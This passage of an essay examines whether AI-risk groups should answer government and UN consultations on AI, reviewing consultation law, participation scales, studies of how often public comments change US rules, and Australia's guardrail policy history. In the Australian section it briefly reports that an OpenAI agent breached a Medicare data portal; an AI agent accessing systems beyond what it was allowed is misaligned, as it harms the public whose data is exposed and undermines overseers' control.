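# Effective altruist submissions to government and UN consultations on AI: whether to make them and how

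## What public consultations are and who answers them on AI risk

A public consultation is a formal invitation from a public body to send in views on a policy. Ministries, regulators, parliamentary committees and UN offices all issue them, and usually anyone may reply, including companies, charities, university departments and private citizens. The reply is called a submission or, in US rulemaking, a comment. Governments and parliaments have asked for views on AI since at least 2016. Some replies come from AI-risk groups, which are organisations or volunteer groups that work to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from AI. For a small AI-risk group, a consultation is one of the few ways to reach government without contacts. What the group can expect in return varies a great deal between types of consultation.

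Public consultations are most common in wealthy democracies, according to Animal Ask, a research group that serves the animal advocacy movement and has studied consultations as a way for small organisations to gain influence. Authoritarian governments sometimes hold them too, as they do elections, to appear democratic. Officials also consult informally with people they choose. Animal Ask suspects that informal consultations are more valuable than open ones because fewer groups compete for attention, but groups can take part only if invited.

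### From the published call to the government's response

In Britain, a consultation stays on one web page from start to finish. Under the government's publishing guide, *Consultations*, a department sets a closing date, when the page's status changes from "open" to "closed" and the contact details disappear. The department should publish its response within twelve weeks of closing, and the status becomes "concluded" once it posts the response or the outcome. Under *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), the response should also state how many replies came in and how they informed the policy. In the web notice that accompanies those principles, *Consultation principles* (2012, last updated in 2018), the government promises to consult only on issues that are "genuinely undecided". The government set these rules for itself and can miss its deadlines.

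It did so in a case that Animal Ask describes. In December 2020 the environment department opened a consultation on the transport of live animals, with specific proposals including new maximum journey times and a ban on exporting livestock for slaughter. The consultation closed on 25 February 2021 with 11,395 responses, 7,445 of them identical texts from a campaign by the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. In August, well past the twelve-week mark, the department published a summary that gave the share of respondents for and against each proposal. About 87% agreed that the export journeys were unnecessary, and the government confirmed the ban. On journey times, farmers and welfare groups wanted opposite changes. The government kept most of its proposed limits but doubled the one for newly weaned pigs, from six hours to twelve. The changes still needed legislation.

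Animal Ask credits the RSPCA campaign with a large part in the decision on exports. That may be right, but the government had proposed the ban before anyone answered the consultation, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened without the campaign.

### What the public body owes the respondent

People use the word "consultation" for procedures that carry very different obligations. Five types cover most of what an AI-risk group will meet.

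| Type | Stage | Legal duty to respond | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking (US) | Agency has proposed a binding rule | Must consider comments and answer significant ones | Final rule with reasons |
| Request for information, or call for evidence | Before any text exists | Usually none | Background for later policy |
| Government consultation on a draft (UK) | Proposal exists, decision still open | Must weigh responses in some cases; the published reply is a matter of policy | Government response, then a decision |
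| Parliamentary inquiry (UK) | Whenever a committee picks the topic | None to the respondent; government replies to the committee | Committee report and government reply |
| UN call for inputs | Before a report or meeting | Usually none | Report or meeting that may draw on the inputs |

Respondents have the strongest legal position in notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), a US agency that wants to make a binding rule must publish a notice with the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. It must then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and attach to the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) says that the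 comment period is typically 30 days or more and that agencies must also respond to "significant" comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) takes "significant" to cover comments that bring new information or analysis, or that argue how and why the proposal should change. A letter that only expresses support or alarm would not qualify. Courts can enforce the duty to respond by striking down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped the required procedure.

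The exceptions are wide, though. Section 553 does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to grants and contracts, and a government can shape AI through any of these. General statements of policy need no comment period. Agencies can also skip the procedure for "good cause". According to *Federal Rulemaking*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, agencies often invite comments on rules issued this way but do not always respond to them.

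An agency issues a request for information before it has a draft to defend. The US telecommunications agency NTIA issued one in February 2024 on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The British equivalent is a call for evidence. Respondents can still influence how officials frame the problem at this stage, but officials usually don't have to answer them.

English law shows how much turns on whether a proposal exists. The basic standard comes from a 1985 dispute over school closures in the London borough of Brent, in which most parents received a thin consultation document on 4 or 5 June and had to reply by 15 June. The UK Supreme Court, in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), endorsed the four requirements that lawyers now call the Gunning criteria, after that earlier case:

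1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

Haringey council asked residents how to share out a cut in council tax relief without mentioning other ways to cover the shortfall, such as higher taxes or the use of reserves. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses raised an alternative. The court declared the exercise unlawful but declined to order a new one, which it thought disproportionate, so a successful legal challenge can still leave the policy in place.

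Nine years later the Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), limited when these criteria apply. A lower court had quashed the government's National Disability Strategy because the survey that preceded it told disabled people too little about what the strategy might contain. The appeal judges reversed that ruling and held that the criteria apply only where an authority proposes a specific decision that is likely to have a direct, usually adverse, effect on a person or a defined group. The proposal must also be definite enough for the authority to explain it. The strategy was only an "inchoate plan" at the time of the survey, and it ended up as a set of general commitments. Officials had repeatedly used the word "consultation", but this made no legal difference. The judges left open whether the criteria bind a body that consults voluntarily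 on a decision that meets these conditions.

None of these cases concerned AI, but a call for views on national AI principles, or on how to think about frontier models, looks much more like the disability survey than like a school closure. An AI-risk group that answers such a call in England probably has no legal way to make officials engage with its response.

In a parliamentary inquiry, respondents write to legislators who scrutinise the government. According to the House of Commons guidance for witnesses, a select committee usually chooses a topic, invites written evidence, questions some witnesses in person and then publishes a report with recommendations. The government must formally respond to the report and should do so within two months. It may ask the committee for more time, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Because the government replies to the committee, ministers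 answer a point made in a submission only if the committee takes it up, but the point then carries the committee's authority.

UN calls for inputs promise respondents the least. In spring 2026, the Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, an independent expert with a UN mandate, asked for contributions. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for inputs on assessing the implementation of cultural rights* (2026) said that these would inform the research and "may be referenced" in the report. Similarly, inputs to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would "help inform" its first session, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

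### The IAP2 spectrum

Legal duty is one way to sort consultations. Another is how much of the decision the public body shares. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run such exercises, publishes a widely used scale with five levels, each with a promise to the public. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* explains them for its own staff:

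- **Inform:** the body supplies balanced information and takes no input.
- **Consult:** it asks for feedback at set points, listens, and reports how the input influenced the decision.
- **Involve:** it works with the public throughout, with dialogue in both directions, and keeps the decision.
- **Collaborate:** it develops the options together with the public and adopts their advice as far as possible.
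- **Empower:** it hands the decision over. The promise at this level, in the words of IAP2 (2022), is "We will implement what you decide."

Written consultations normally fall under IAP2's "consult" level, which the Fish and Wildlife Service calls the basic minimum for public input. This level involves no dialogue and no chance to work through a disagreement, but it includes a promise of feedback on what the input changed. A request for information or a UN call may never provide that feedback, so some exercises that officials describe as consultations don't meet IAP2's standard for "consult". Governments can also do more than invite written submissions. Alongside its 2023 discussion paper on responsible AI, Australia held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables with 204 participants in all.

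The names of the levels may soon change. IAP2 (2026) ran a survey on a revised spectrum until 17 June. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that the working group sent its recommendations in late July. "Inform" would no longer count as a level of participation, and "consult" would become "providing input", partly because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries. IAP2 had not adopted the changes when that account appeared.

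### Effective altruism and the groups that answer

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around Oxford in about 2010, and its members have put money and careers into causes including malaria prevention, farmed animal welfare and reducing severe AI risk. Their main common trait is the habit of asking what else the same hours or money could have achieved, and what would have happened anyway. This is why people in the movement argue even about whether to answer a government questionnaire. Many AI-risk groups have ties to effective altruism through their staff or funders, while others have none or prefer not to use the label.

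Research centres and think tanks write the most conventional submissions. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, co-wrote evidence for a House of Commons committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. According to CLTR's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the submission recommended expert bodies that could spot gaps in regulation, consideration of more anticipatory rules for extreme risks, and international work on shared risks.

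National advocacy groups follow one country's policy process across many consultations. GAP's *AI Safety* page lists the work of Good Ancestors, an Australian group, on a Senate inquiry, a New South Wales inquiry and the federal plan for mandatory guardrails on AI. It also lists work on consumer law, cyber security and automated decision-making. Few people worried about catastrophic AI risk would think to look at a review of consumer law. Good Ancestors also supports Australians for AI Safety, a community group that has made its own submissions.

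Volunteer campaigns have less time and specialist knowledge. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, organises partly through online discussion threads. In one thread, *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, a member proposed that a small team answer a call for evidence that closed on 2 January 2026. The government wanted to relax certain regulations for trials of AI products and had asked which protections it should not relax. The member saw this question as a chance to call for safety measures against existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and to "normalise those conversations" among policymakers.

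AI-risk groups are a small share of respondents. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) sorts the responses to three AI consultations by type of respondent. Australia's discussion paper drew 510 submissions, of which the government published 447; 161 of those came from individuals, 106 from firms and 65 from non-profits. NTIA's request drew 326 comments, including 241 from individuals and 17 from non-profits. Colombia received 73 responses to its AI roadmap, more than half from academics and three from civil society organisations. These counts have no separate category for AI-risk groups. Most would be counted as non-profits or research institutes, and a volunteer who writes in their own name would be counted as an individual.

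### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether consultation submissions change policy. Animal Ask reads the academic literature as showing that they often do, but not always, and gives no figure. Aaronson and Moreno looked at AI consultations in three countries and concluded that officials in all three were not responsive to the few people who took part. Both findings can be true, because a government can give the public no sign that it listened and still borrow a paragraph from a well-informed submission. Influence may also be slow and hard to trace. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion headed "At this point, we need an 80k page...", one participant suspected that years of answers to calls for evidence had helped make extreme AI risk a respectable subject in British policy. This is an informed guess that would be difficult to test.

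The other disagreement is about whether submissions are worth the time. Animal Ask argues for taking part because the windows are short but predictable, and a submission is "very cheap and easy" to make. But its own review of the evidence finds that demonstrated expertise may matter most, including technical knowledge and answers to the likely counterarguments. A submission of that quality takes time, which is hardest to spare for a group with two or three staff who could spend the same week on research or on meetings with officials. The forum author who started the discussion wanted more effective altruists to answer public calls, but complained in the same series of posts that too many people in policy were "confusing movement with progress". The example was a campaign that wins a national youth council with no mandate, after which policymakers still ignore young people, now through the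 council, while the campaigners believe they have done their job.

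## How often public comments change policy

Most evidence on the effect of submissions comes from US rulemaking. Agencies there publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule, so anyone can compare what people asked for with what the agency did. Earlier studies typically covered tens to hundreds of rules. Researchers can now cover many thousands by using language models, though the models make mistakes.

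### The DOCKET dataset

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies for the years 2016 to 2026. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the FCC, the communications regulator, most of them in a single dispute over net neutrality in 2017. The main results exclude the FCC's comments and are based on about 8.3 million comments with readable text from regulations.gov, the government's main comment site.

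The team used language models to extract the provisions from each rule and the claims from each comment. A provision is a single instruction, such as a ban on boats entering a stretch of river, and a claim is a specific statement about what a provision does or should do. Many comments are copies of a campaign letter, so the team grouped near-identical texts and counted each group once, which means a campaign of 50,000 letters counts the same as one letter.

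A search program paired claims with provisions of similar content, a second model discarded the weak pairs, and a third checked whether each remaining claim addressed its provision. This produced about a million links between claims and proposed provisions, and 494,487 between claims and final ones. The team also linked comments to the replies that agencies publish with their final rules.

Uptake means that wording or substance a submission asked for appears in the final policy. To measure it, the team drew 1,000 linked pairs of comments and provisions in which the final text differed from the proposal. In 800 of them the agency had modified an existing provision, and in 200 it had added a new one. According to a model's comparison of the texts, the agency had taken up wording from 10.8% of the comments linked to modified provisions and had met the commenter's concern in its own words for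 another 11.8%. For added provisions the shares were 26% and 32%. Although every provision in the sample was new or changed, about 70% of the comments had no visible effect. In half of those cases the comment only shared a topic with the provision, and in the other half the agency had rejected the suggestion.

An agency can adopt part of a comment, as one transport rule shows. The department had proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. One commenter argued that notices about every loading would be expensive, and that airlines should only have to tell passengers when a wheelchair was *not* on board. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether the wheelchair is on board, including whether it was too large or heavy to fit. Passengers therefore get the warning the commenter wanted, but airlines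 must also notify them when the wheelchair is on board.

How far the model's labels can be trusted is unclear. In a blind check of 70 cases, a human annotator confirmed 80% of the 51 that the model had labelled as borrowed wording, but also found borrowed wording in most of the 19 that it had labelled as something else. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the model did not inflate the uptake rate on this sample. That seems fair, but the check also suggests that borrowed wording is hard to distinguish from everything else, especially as the annotator saw the shared phrases highlighted.

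The team tested other parts of the method separately. In the net neutrality case, where the FCC had cited individual comments by number, their matching recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links. An annotator also reviewed about ten labels for each of eleven steps (the paper's main text gives the number as 50) and agreed with 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The annotator already knew the model's answer, which makes agreement easier. The review also left out the links between claims and final provisions, which make up the uptake sample.

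### Why the uptake rate is not a success rate

Someone who reads that agencies adopt the wording of 11% to 26% of comments could easily take this for the chance that a comment succeeds. It isn't, because the team measured uptake only where the text had changed. DOCKET has both a proposal and a final rule for 6,954 dockets (a docket is an agency's file on one rulemaking). The proposed provisions in them fared as follows:

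| What happened to the proposed provision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as proposed | 80,246 | 49% |
| Modified | 12,466 | 8% |
| Dropped | 70,279 | 43% |

Agencies also added 71,857 provisions that had not been in the proposals.

The success rate of comments depends heavily on which claims are counted, as a rough calculation shows. Agencies modified 13% of the provisions that survived into a final rule. Suppose that commenters had spread their claims evenly over all the surviving provisions, and that agencies took up wording from 10.8% of the claims about modified provisions and from none of the claims about the rest. Then about 1.5% of all these claims would have reached the final text, or 3% if paraphrases are included.

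The true figure could well be higher, because commenters concentrate on disputed provisions and some provisions were removed because people objected to them. On the other hand, the uptake sample contained only claims that the team had already linked to a final provision, and most claims have no such link.

The counts in the table are also uncertain. When the team sorted the modified provisions by type of change, 39% were cosmetic edits or clearer definitions, and another 24% were failed matches between texts on different topics. The number of dropped provisions also looks too high. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded*, used a different method on rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and counted fewer than 2% of the obligations as dropped. DOCKET probably counts some heavily rewritten provisions twice, once as dropped and once as added, because its matching failed to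 pair the old and new texts.

Comparing draft and final texts also misses some successes. If a company asks an agency to weaken a requirement, and a charity's comment persuades the agency to leave it alone, the provision counts as unchanged and the charity gets no credit. This matters for AI-risk groups, which will often want to defend a safety requirement already in the draft. The method also leaves out the reasons agencies give for their rules, which many commenters attack.

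### Answers without changes

An agency can respond to a comment without changing the rule. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, tracked changes to the binding provisions of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, excluding the preambles, where agencies discuss the comments. In about two thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

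Love attributes this to the legal duty to respond to significant comments, which comes more from the courts than from the statute. Levin, in a 2025 essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, describes how courts and agencies have added extensive interpretation to a sparse text over eight decades. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), an issue brief for people who want to support lawsuits against rules, points out that a court can invalidate a rule solely because the agency failed to account for a comment. The risk to agencies will grow if courts generally adopt the stricter scrutiny that the Supreme Court applied in *Ohio v. EPA*. Officials therefore protect a rule when they cite a critical comment and explain why the agency disagrees. On Love's account, agencies build a record they can defend in court while remaining free to decide the policy.

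Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators and found that 80% were purely informational. Threats of any kind were rare, and only a very small fraction of the legal threats led to a lawsuit. But every commenting organisation that later sued had made a legal threat in its comment. Agencies therefore have some reason to answer comments that threaten legal action with particular care, whatever they think of the argument.

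DOCKET similarly finds that a reply from an agency usually doesn't mean it adopted the commenter's wording. When agencies responded to a comment, they agreed with it 25% of the time, agreed in part 11% of the time and disagreed 35% of the time. Most of the remaining replies only acknowledged the comment or were unclear. Agencies took up the commenter's wording in 74% of cases when they agreed, 2.6% when they disagreed and 2.5% when they only acknowledged the comment.

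The two studies used different methods and found similar, though not fully comparable, shares. In DOCKET, agencies agreed at least partly with 36% of the comments they answered, but some of those comments may have supported the proposal as it was. In the rules Love studied, about a third of citations came with a change. About a third of answered comments is a reasonable starting point for binding US rules.

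Most comments get no answer, though. DOCKET separately tested how well AI-written comments resemble human ones, using 558 selected dockets. In these dockets, agencies answered 6.5% of all comments and 17% of the medium and long ones that were not form letters. For groups of comments that addressed a specific provision, the response rate was 54%. If a third of the answers came with a change, a change would have accompanied about 6% of the longer comments and 18% of the provision-specific ones. These estimates combine results from two different samples, so they are only a rough guide, and they don't show whether the comments caused the changes.

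The rate is higher if we count issues instead of comments. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. An issue is more likely to lead to a change than a single comment is, since dozens of organisations may raise the same issue. Requests to clarify the language led to a change more than half the time, but requests to change the policy did so significantly less often. An AI-risk group would mostly be requesting policy changes.

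### Business groups and citizen groups

Averages also obscure differences between commenters. The best-known American study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. This contradicted earlier studies, which had found influence more evenly spread.

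Later work partly supports them. In the US, the White House budget office (OMB) reviews many rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can lobby at that stage too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 such rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. By contrast, Fan and Yao studied heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had reworded, and found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those with editorial changes but only 57% of those with substantive ones. However, the pattern was not clear within individual rulemakings, and the researchers had to infer from each submission's title whether it came from an organisation.

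*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that, by contrast, business actors in the EU were less successful overall than citizen groups in influencing legislation. Business actors could protect their interests when there was little conflict between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role. The study used the positions of more than a thousand organisations and other non-state actors. Its data covered 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission introduced between 2008 and 2010, according to the researchers' summary for a general audience, *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015). Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests.

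Their explanation for the result is that by 2008 the single market was complete in most areas, so much of the new legislation aimed to protect consumers or the environment. Citizen groups tended to want roughly what the Commission was already proposing, while businesses were trying to stop it. If this is right, citizen groups would presumably lose their advantage when a government sets out to loosen rules. An AI-risk group, especially one outside the EU, should therefore check whether a proposal would tighten or loosen rules before treating the European result as good news.

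There is also European evidence that information matters. Klüver's *The Power of Information* used text analysis of European Commission consultations to test what explained success among 2,696 interest groups. Groups did better when their side, meaning all the groups that wanted the same outcome, supplied more information in total to the EU institutions. The information that a single group supplied was not decisive. A small organisation with one very good paper may therefore gain less from it than it expects, unless others on its side also send in evidence.

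Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 1,444 interest group comments on 40 rules and found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence, whereas attention from the president did not. AI gets plenty of attention from Congress. If the pattern holds, comments on AI rules could have less effect than comments on rules that Congress ignores, though nobody has tested this.

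### The attribution problem

All of these studies are observational. They compare what people asked for with what happened, and a match can have several explanations. For example, the official may have agreed with the group from the start. A group deciding whether to write needs to know its counterfactual influence, meaning the difference its submission would make to the outcome.

The EU results don't show whether lobbying caused the outcomes. If the Commission proposes a consumer protection law, consumer groups support it and the law passes, the groups count as successful even if their letters had no effect. In related work on more than 100 EU policy issues, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall studied how close lobbyists' positions were to those of policymakers. Lobbyists may be close to policymakers because they persuaded them, or because they already liked the policy.

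Shared wording seems to be better evidence that a comment changed a rule than a shared position is, but it can also mislead. One of the strongest cases of direct uptake in DOCKET concerns a plan by the US aviation regulator to restrict an area of airspace on weekdays. A commenter objected that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, for two hours a day, so a temporary restriction would be enough. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year. The number matches, but the commenter was describing the planned use of the airspace, so it probably came from the people who wanted the restriction. The agency did not grant the commenter's request for a temporary restriction.

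Several commenters may have asked for the same change, which makes it hard to tell whose comment had an effect. Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, call this a principal challenge for the field. They tried to get around it by studying a narrower outcome than policy, the research that the EPA cited in its analysis of a major air pollution rule. They compared the comments with the research the agency used and checked how its citations changed afterwards. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect. If a charity had recommended the same papers as a senator, comparing only the charity's letter with the final analysis would have made the charity look influential.

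Finally, agencies often change their drafts for reasons of their own. Fan and Yao provide the best measure of this. They extracted 12,243 obligations from proposed EPA rules and matched them with a sample of about 70,000 comments. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others, and most of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. A group that commented on an obligation and then saw it change would have been wrong to take all the credit, because about half would have changed anyway.

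Comments may not have caused the remaining gap of 17.5 percentage points either, because controversial rules both attract more comments and change more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference shrank and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the plausible range ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are consistent with either a substantial effect or none.

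Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. Many obligations had both, which blurs the comparison. If comments worked like votes, opposition should have produced more changes than support. Fan and Yao suggest that comments may partly signal which provisions deserve another look, while other forces drive most of the revisions, such as OMB review, technical reconsideration within the agency, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation.

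The sample is limited to 36 rulemakings from one agency, chosen to favour those that drew a lot of attention, and 29 of them yielded usable obligations. The matching may also have missed comments that addressed an obligation in general terms. But the finding that text often changes where nobody asked is a reason for caution about every uptake figure, including DOCKET's. Libgober and Rashin write that scholars have moved past doubting whether comments *ever* matter, and they list evidence of influence at several US agencies. That is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical comment matters, or that a particular one did.

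### From binding rules to requests for information

The evidence so far is about binding rules and legislation. AI-risk groups more often face requests for information, and hardly anyone has measured what responding to them achieves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center noted, in work for the US agriculture department on comments about existing regulations, that the literature mostly covers comments in rulemaking.

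DOCKET shows that rulemaking data are of little use for estimating how often comments change AI policy. The dataset includes 19 dockets and 3,855 comments from NTIA, the telecommunications agency that ran the 2024 request on open AI models. But NTIA rarely issues binding rules, and the dataset contains only two of its proposals. None of the 494,487 links between comments and final provisions comes from NTIA, and only 215 come from NIST, the US standards institute, which does much of the government's technical work on AI.

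Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, could not test whether comments on federal AI consultations had any influence, because many of the consultations had not led to a regulation. They instead studied the evidence that commenters cited. Their sample was 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments before they removed the short and duplicate ones. They included only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance document.

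Requests for information may work differently because agencies have no legal duty to reply to submissions. They therefore largely lack the motive Love describes for citing comments, and respondents lack the leverage of a possible lawsuit. But a citation in the agency's report might mean more than one in a rule, since officials had less need to include it. The absence of a citation is also harder to interpret, because an official may have used the submission in a memo that nobody outside the agency will see.

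The agency also has less to defend at this stage. Researchers on EU lobbying generally expect influence to be greatest while officials are still formulating a policy. DOCKET contains weak evidence of this, since agencies took up wording from 26% of the linked comments on added provisions but only 10.8% of those on modified ones. Officials may borrow more readily when writing from scratch. But agencies may have added some of those provisions because commenters asked for them, in which case we can infer little from the higher rate about how officials draft new text.

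A submission that officials like may still change nothing, because the agency may never write a rule. The 6% and 18% figures above assume that a final rule appeared. For a request for information, a group has to multiply its chance of influence by the chance that the request leads to any policy at all, and that policy may be a voluntary framework or a report. Klüver's study of Commission consultations may be a closer comparison, since the Commission often consults before it proposes a law, but that process is also meant to produce legislation. For AI, most of the available evidence comes from following individual consultations to the reports and strategies that came out of them.

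## What happened to submissions in earlier AI consultations

Six AI consultations from 2023 to 2025 are documented well enough to compare what people asked for with what governments then published. None was a notice-and-comment rulemaking, so officials were mostly free to ignore the submissions. The smallest consultation, in California, received just over 60 submissions, and the largest, for the White House's AI Action Plan, received 10,068.

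### Australia: guardrails proposed, dropped and revived

On 1 June 2023 Australia's industry department published a discussion paper asking whether the country had the right governance arrangements for safe and responsible AI. Submissions closed on 4 August. While the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. The department received 510 submissions. About 20% came from people writing in a personal capacity, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Aaronson and Moreno put the share at 36% of the published submissions.

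Good Ancestors, an Australian AI-risk group, feared that the government was disregarding catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. *Safe and Responsible AI* lists the five requests in its submission. The group also helped other people write submissions. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research non-profit, objected that the department's approach did not acknowledge the new risks to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

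The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It reported that almost all submitters wanted it to act against the harms of AI, and that they broadly agreed voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and to consider specific obligations for frontier models.

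Good Ancestors' requests fared as follows, both in that response and afterwards:

| Request in 2023 | Interim response, January 2024 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks | Mentions "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" | 2024 proposals paper discusses catastrophic harm and loss of control |
| Manage present, growing and novel risks | Promise to consider obligations for frontier models | Guardrails proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025; frontier obligations announced in 2026 |
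| Lead and join international efforts | Commitment to follow up the first global AI summit | Work with other countries' AI safety institutes |
| Fund safety research and an Australian AI lab | Voluntary safety standard and a temporary expert group | AI Safety Institute announced in late 2025 |
| Hold people accountable for harm caused by AI | Review of existing laws, with no general change to liability | Criminal law reform under consideration since November 2026 |

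In the first row, the government acknowledged the risks of frontier models after two organisations had complained that the department overlooked them, but officials would probably have written something similar without any submissions on the subject. In November 2023, after the consultation had closed, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI Safety Summit. The government's words about risks to humanity come from a passage promising to act consistently with that declaration. The submissions may still have made it easier to apply the idea to domestic law.

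The effect of a single submission is easier to trace in the case of ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decision-making. Campbell (2024) reports in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response* that the government based a diagram of the harms at each stage of an AI system's life on the centre's submission. It also cited a report on generative AI that two of the centre's professors co-led. The centre influenced how officials described the problem, which is a modest form of uptake.

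The promised consultation on guardrails opened on 5 September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten guardrails for developers and deployers, and a way to define high-risk AI. Its *Published responses* page records more than 300 submissions. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* welcomes the consultation paper as much more mature than its predecessor because it covered weaponisation, loss of control and accidents with AI agents. The group supported the general direction but argued that one set of guardrails for every model and company would regulate too much, too little or both. The department allowed less than half as much time for submissions as in 2023, so Good Ancestors could not coordinate a response from Australians for AI Safety, the community group it supports.

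On 2 December 2025 the government abandoned the idea and said in its National AI Plan that it would rely on existing laws to manage emerging risks (Reuters, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). The new position was close to what industry groups had asked for in 2023. According to ADM+S, the government had by then also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, although many submissions had recommended one.

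AI-risk groups did get an AI safety institute in Australia. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, Good Ancestors had explained how the country could set one up to evaluate advanced systems, drive safety research and work with foreign counterparts. Good Ancestors (2025) raised the lack of an institute again in a submission on cyber security. A few months later the government announced one, with a budget of A$30 million, to "evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely actions" (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Its functions match the proposal well, and the group had made the same specific request through several channels over two years. But Britain and the US had set up such institutes first, and Australia was already working with them through an international network, so it had its own reasons to want one.

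The government then returned to mandatory rules by a different route. In mid-2026 it announced national AI standards that it expected to legislate early the next year. These would cover large data centres and AI training and set requirements on energy, water and safety, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. In September the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November it announced an AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that breach mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and disclose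 their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

Much of this resembles what the government had been considering in January 2024, when it listed external testing by independent experts and the reporting of security vulnerabilities as options. The breach brought it about within two months, after two consultations with more than 800 submissions had not done so in two and a half years. The immediate source was a rapid review by government agencies, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The submissions may still have mattered, because officials who need a policy quickly tend to use ideas they already have. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and finding out would require asking the officials.

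### Open model weights in the US and a roadmap in Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compare the 2023 Australian consultation with two others. They chose countries from different regions whose governments publish the comments they receive (Canada's does not). For each consultation, they listed and classified the respondents, then looked at how the government reached the public, what background material it supplied and whether it showed that it had used the feedback. They then placed each country on the IAP2 participation scale, to which they added two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive".

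The American case is NTIA's request for comment on open model weights (trained parameters that anyone can download), which closed on 27 March 2024. It had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Of the 326 comments, 81 came from anonymous individuals, who strongly favoured open-source AI. AI-risk groups tend to be more cautious about it because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

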